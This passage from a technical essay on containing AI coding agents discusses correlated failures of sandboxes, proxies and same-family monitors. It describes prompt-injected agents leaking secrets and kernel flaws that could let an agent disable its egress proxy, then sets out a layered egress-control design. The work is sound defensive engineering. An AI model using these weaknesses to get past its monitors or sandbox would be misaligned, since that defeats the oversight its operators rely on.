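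The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as often as we would expect if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

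The programmers were students working on one small problem, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. A second version can still help, since most failures affected only one program. But the results support Butler and Finelli's warning against multiplying failure rates. Two teams that build safeguards from the same written rule will also share any error in the rule, however differently they write the code.

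Layers can also depend on the same underlying software. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) tested a coding agent's environment in three configurations. The first used a Kata virtual machine. The second used OpenShell, a newer sandbox with an egress proxy and limits on files and system calls. The third ran OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine. The tests were an attempt to send secrets to an outside address and an attack through the Copy Fail flaw in the Linux kernel.

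| Configuration | Sending secrets out | Kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Kata only | Succeeded | Blocked |
| OpenShell only | Blocked | Reached another container |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

OpenShell has several layers, but they all rely on the same kernel as the agent, and one kernel flaw got past them all even when every layer was active. Red Hat warns that such a flaw could let an attacker alter the proxy. Combining a virtual machine with a proxy worked better because the virtual machine had a separate kernel and the proxy did a different job.

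Red Hat sells the Kata-based product and chose two attacks that fitted its argument, so the results illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. The test also didn't combine the attacks. In the third configuration, the agent and the proxy still shared a kernel inside the virtual machine. An agent that took over that kernel could presumably disable the proxy, and Kata doesn't filter outgoing traffic. Running the proxy in a separate virtual machine would mean they no longer shared a kernel, and putting it on a separate physical computer would also protect it from flaws in the agent's host.

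Using the same model family for an agent and its monitor creates a similar problem, because the two have learned from much of the same data and may accept the same bad arguments. Suppose hidden instructions persuade an agent 1% of the time, and the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic measured for its action classifier. If the failures are independent, 0.17% of attacks succeed. If they have a correlation of 0.1, about 0.54% succeed, because the monitor now misses more than half of the harmful actions a persuaded agent takes.

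Nobody has established that 0.1 is the right figure for any particular pair of models, but models' leniency towards actions presented as their own suggests that the correlation isn't zero. Even a monitor from another developer may have been trained on similar text. An access rule's failures are likely to differ more from a model's, because the rule doesn't read the persuasive text at all.

### An egress control for a coding agent

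Suppose a laboratory wants an agent to fix bugs in a private code repository. The agent has to read the code, install packages, consult documentation and upload its changes. The main danger is that hidden instructions in a file or web page will lead it to send the code or a password to someone else.

The engineers first write down what the agent needs, before choosing any software.

| Need | Rule |
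|---|---|
| Packages | Downloads from the laboratory's own server, which already holds approved copies |
| Source code | Reading one repository and writing to one branch of it, under the laboratory's account |
| Documentation | Reading pages on about 20 listed sites, with no content attached to the request |
| The language model | No connection from the sandbox |
| Anything else | Refuse and record |

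The sandbox doesn't need a connection to the language model because the agent's control loop runs outside it, as in Inspect and the later version of Cowork. This removes the cause of Anthropic's proxy failure, a destination that many customers share.

**What to reuse.** The agent runs in a Firecracker or Kata virtual machine. Envoy runs in a second virtual machine on another computer, where it handles connections and encryption, keeps the logs and adds credentials to approved requests. A standard cloud firewall lets the agent's machine reach only Envoy and lets Envoy reach only the listed destinations.

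Envoy can send a request's details to a separate program and wait for its decision. The laboratory writes this program in under 1,000 lines of Rust. The program receives the task's identity and the request's type, destination, path and size, then returns yes or no. It holds no keys and has no internet access. If it crashes or takes more than a second to answer, Envoy refuses the request.

An attacker who took over this program could approve bad requests, but the firewall would still limit where those requests can go, and Envoy would attach only the laboratory's own credentials. The two lists of destinations need separate reviewers, because if one engineer generates both from the same file, a mistaken entry will pass both layers.

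The engineers test the program by stating a few properties it should have and trying to prove them. For example, it should approve a request to write code only if the request names the task's own repository and branch. Someone who didn't write the program writes the specification, and a third person plants errors to check that the proof fails. The laboratory also pays for an AI to search the code and the rules.

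The testers next attack the complete system, because the proof covers only the decision program. About 300 full campaigns without a success would support an upper bound of 1% on the chance that a campaign succeeds, provided the campaigns pass the exposure checklist. The testers also run the firewall and the decision program separately on the same bad requests to measure how often both would let the same request through.

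The program also needs testing on harmless requests. If a task makes 200 requests and the program wrongly refuses 0.1% of them, 18% of tasks will have at least one wrong refusal. At a rate of 0.01%, this falls to 2% of tasks. The laboratory can measure the rate of wrong refusals before launch by running the program on several weeks of traffic from supervised agents without enforcing its decisions.

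**What to watch in service.** The laboratory can monitor a few figures that should stay close to a known value.

| Measure | Expected value | Likely meaning of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly test requests that reach a forbidden address the laboratory owns | 0 | The egress control is open, so agents should stop |
| Approved requests that the firewall then blocks | 0 | The decision program is wrong, or the two lists differ |
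| Uses of fake passwords planted in the sandbox | 0 | Data has left by an unknown route |
| Tasks that meet a wrong refusal | About 2% | The agent's work has changed, or a rule is too strict |
| Days from a published security fix to its installation | 4 or fewer | Exposure to known flaws is growing |

The hourly test is especially useful because it checks the system as it runs, including any recently changed settings. The other zeros are weaker evidence because they could also mean that nobody has attacked or that the logging has failed.

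Two signs suggest that building the decision program was the wrong choice. The first is that every rule fits into Envoy's ordinary settings, in which case the laboratory should delete the program and keep the rules. The second is that the program has grown to 5,000 lines and begun to decode file formats or manage connections, which mature software already does.

Repeated searches for defects can show whether the code is improving. If each new model still finds serious coding defects after several rounds of repair, the laboratory should simplify the program or replace it. If most incidents come from specification errors, the engineers should rewrite the rules instead.

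The design has also failed if people keep working around it. When engineers ask for a new exception every week, the list of permitted destinations grows until it no longer restricts much. The laboratory may then have to split the work between two kinds of agent, one that can browse widely but cannot read private code, and one that can read the code but has almost no internet access.
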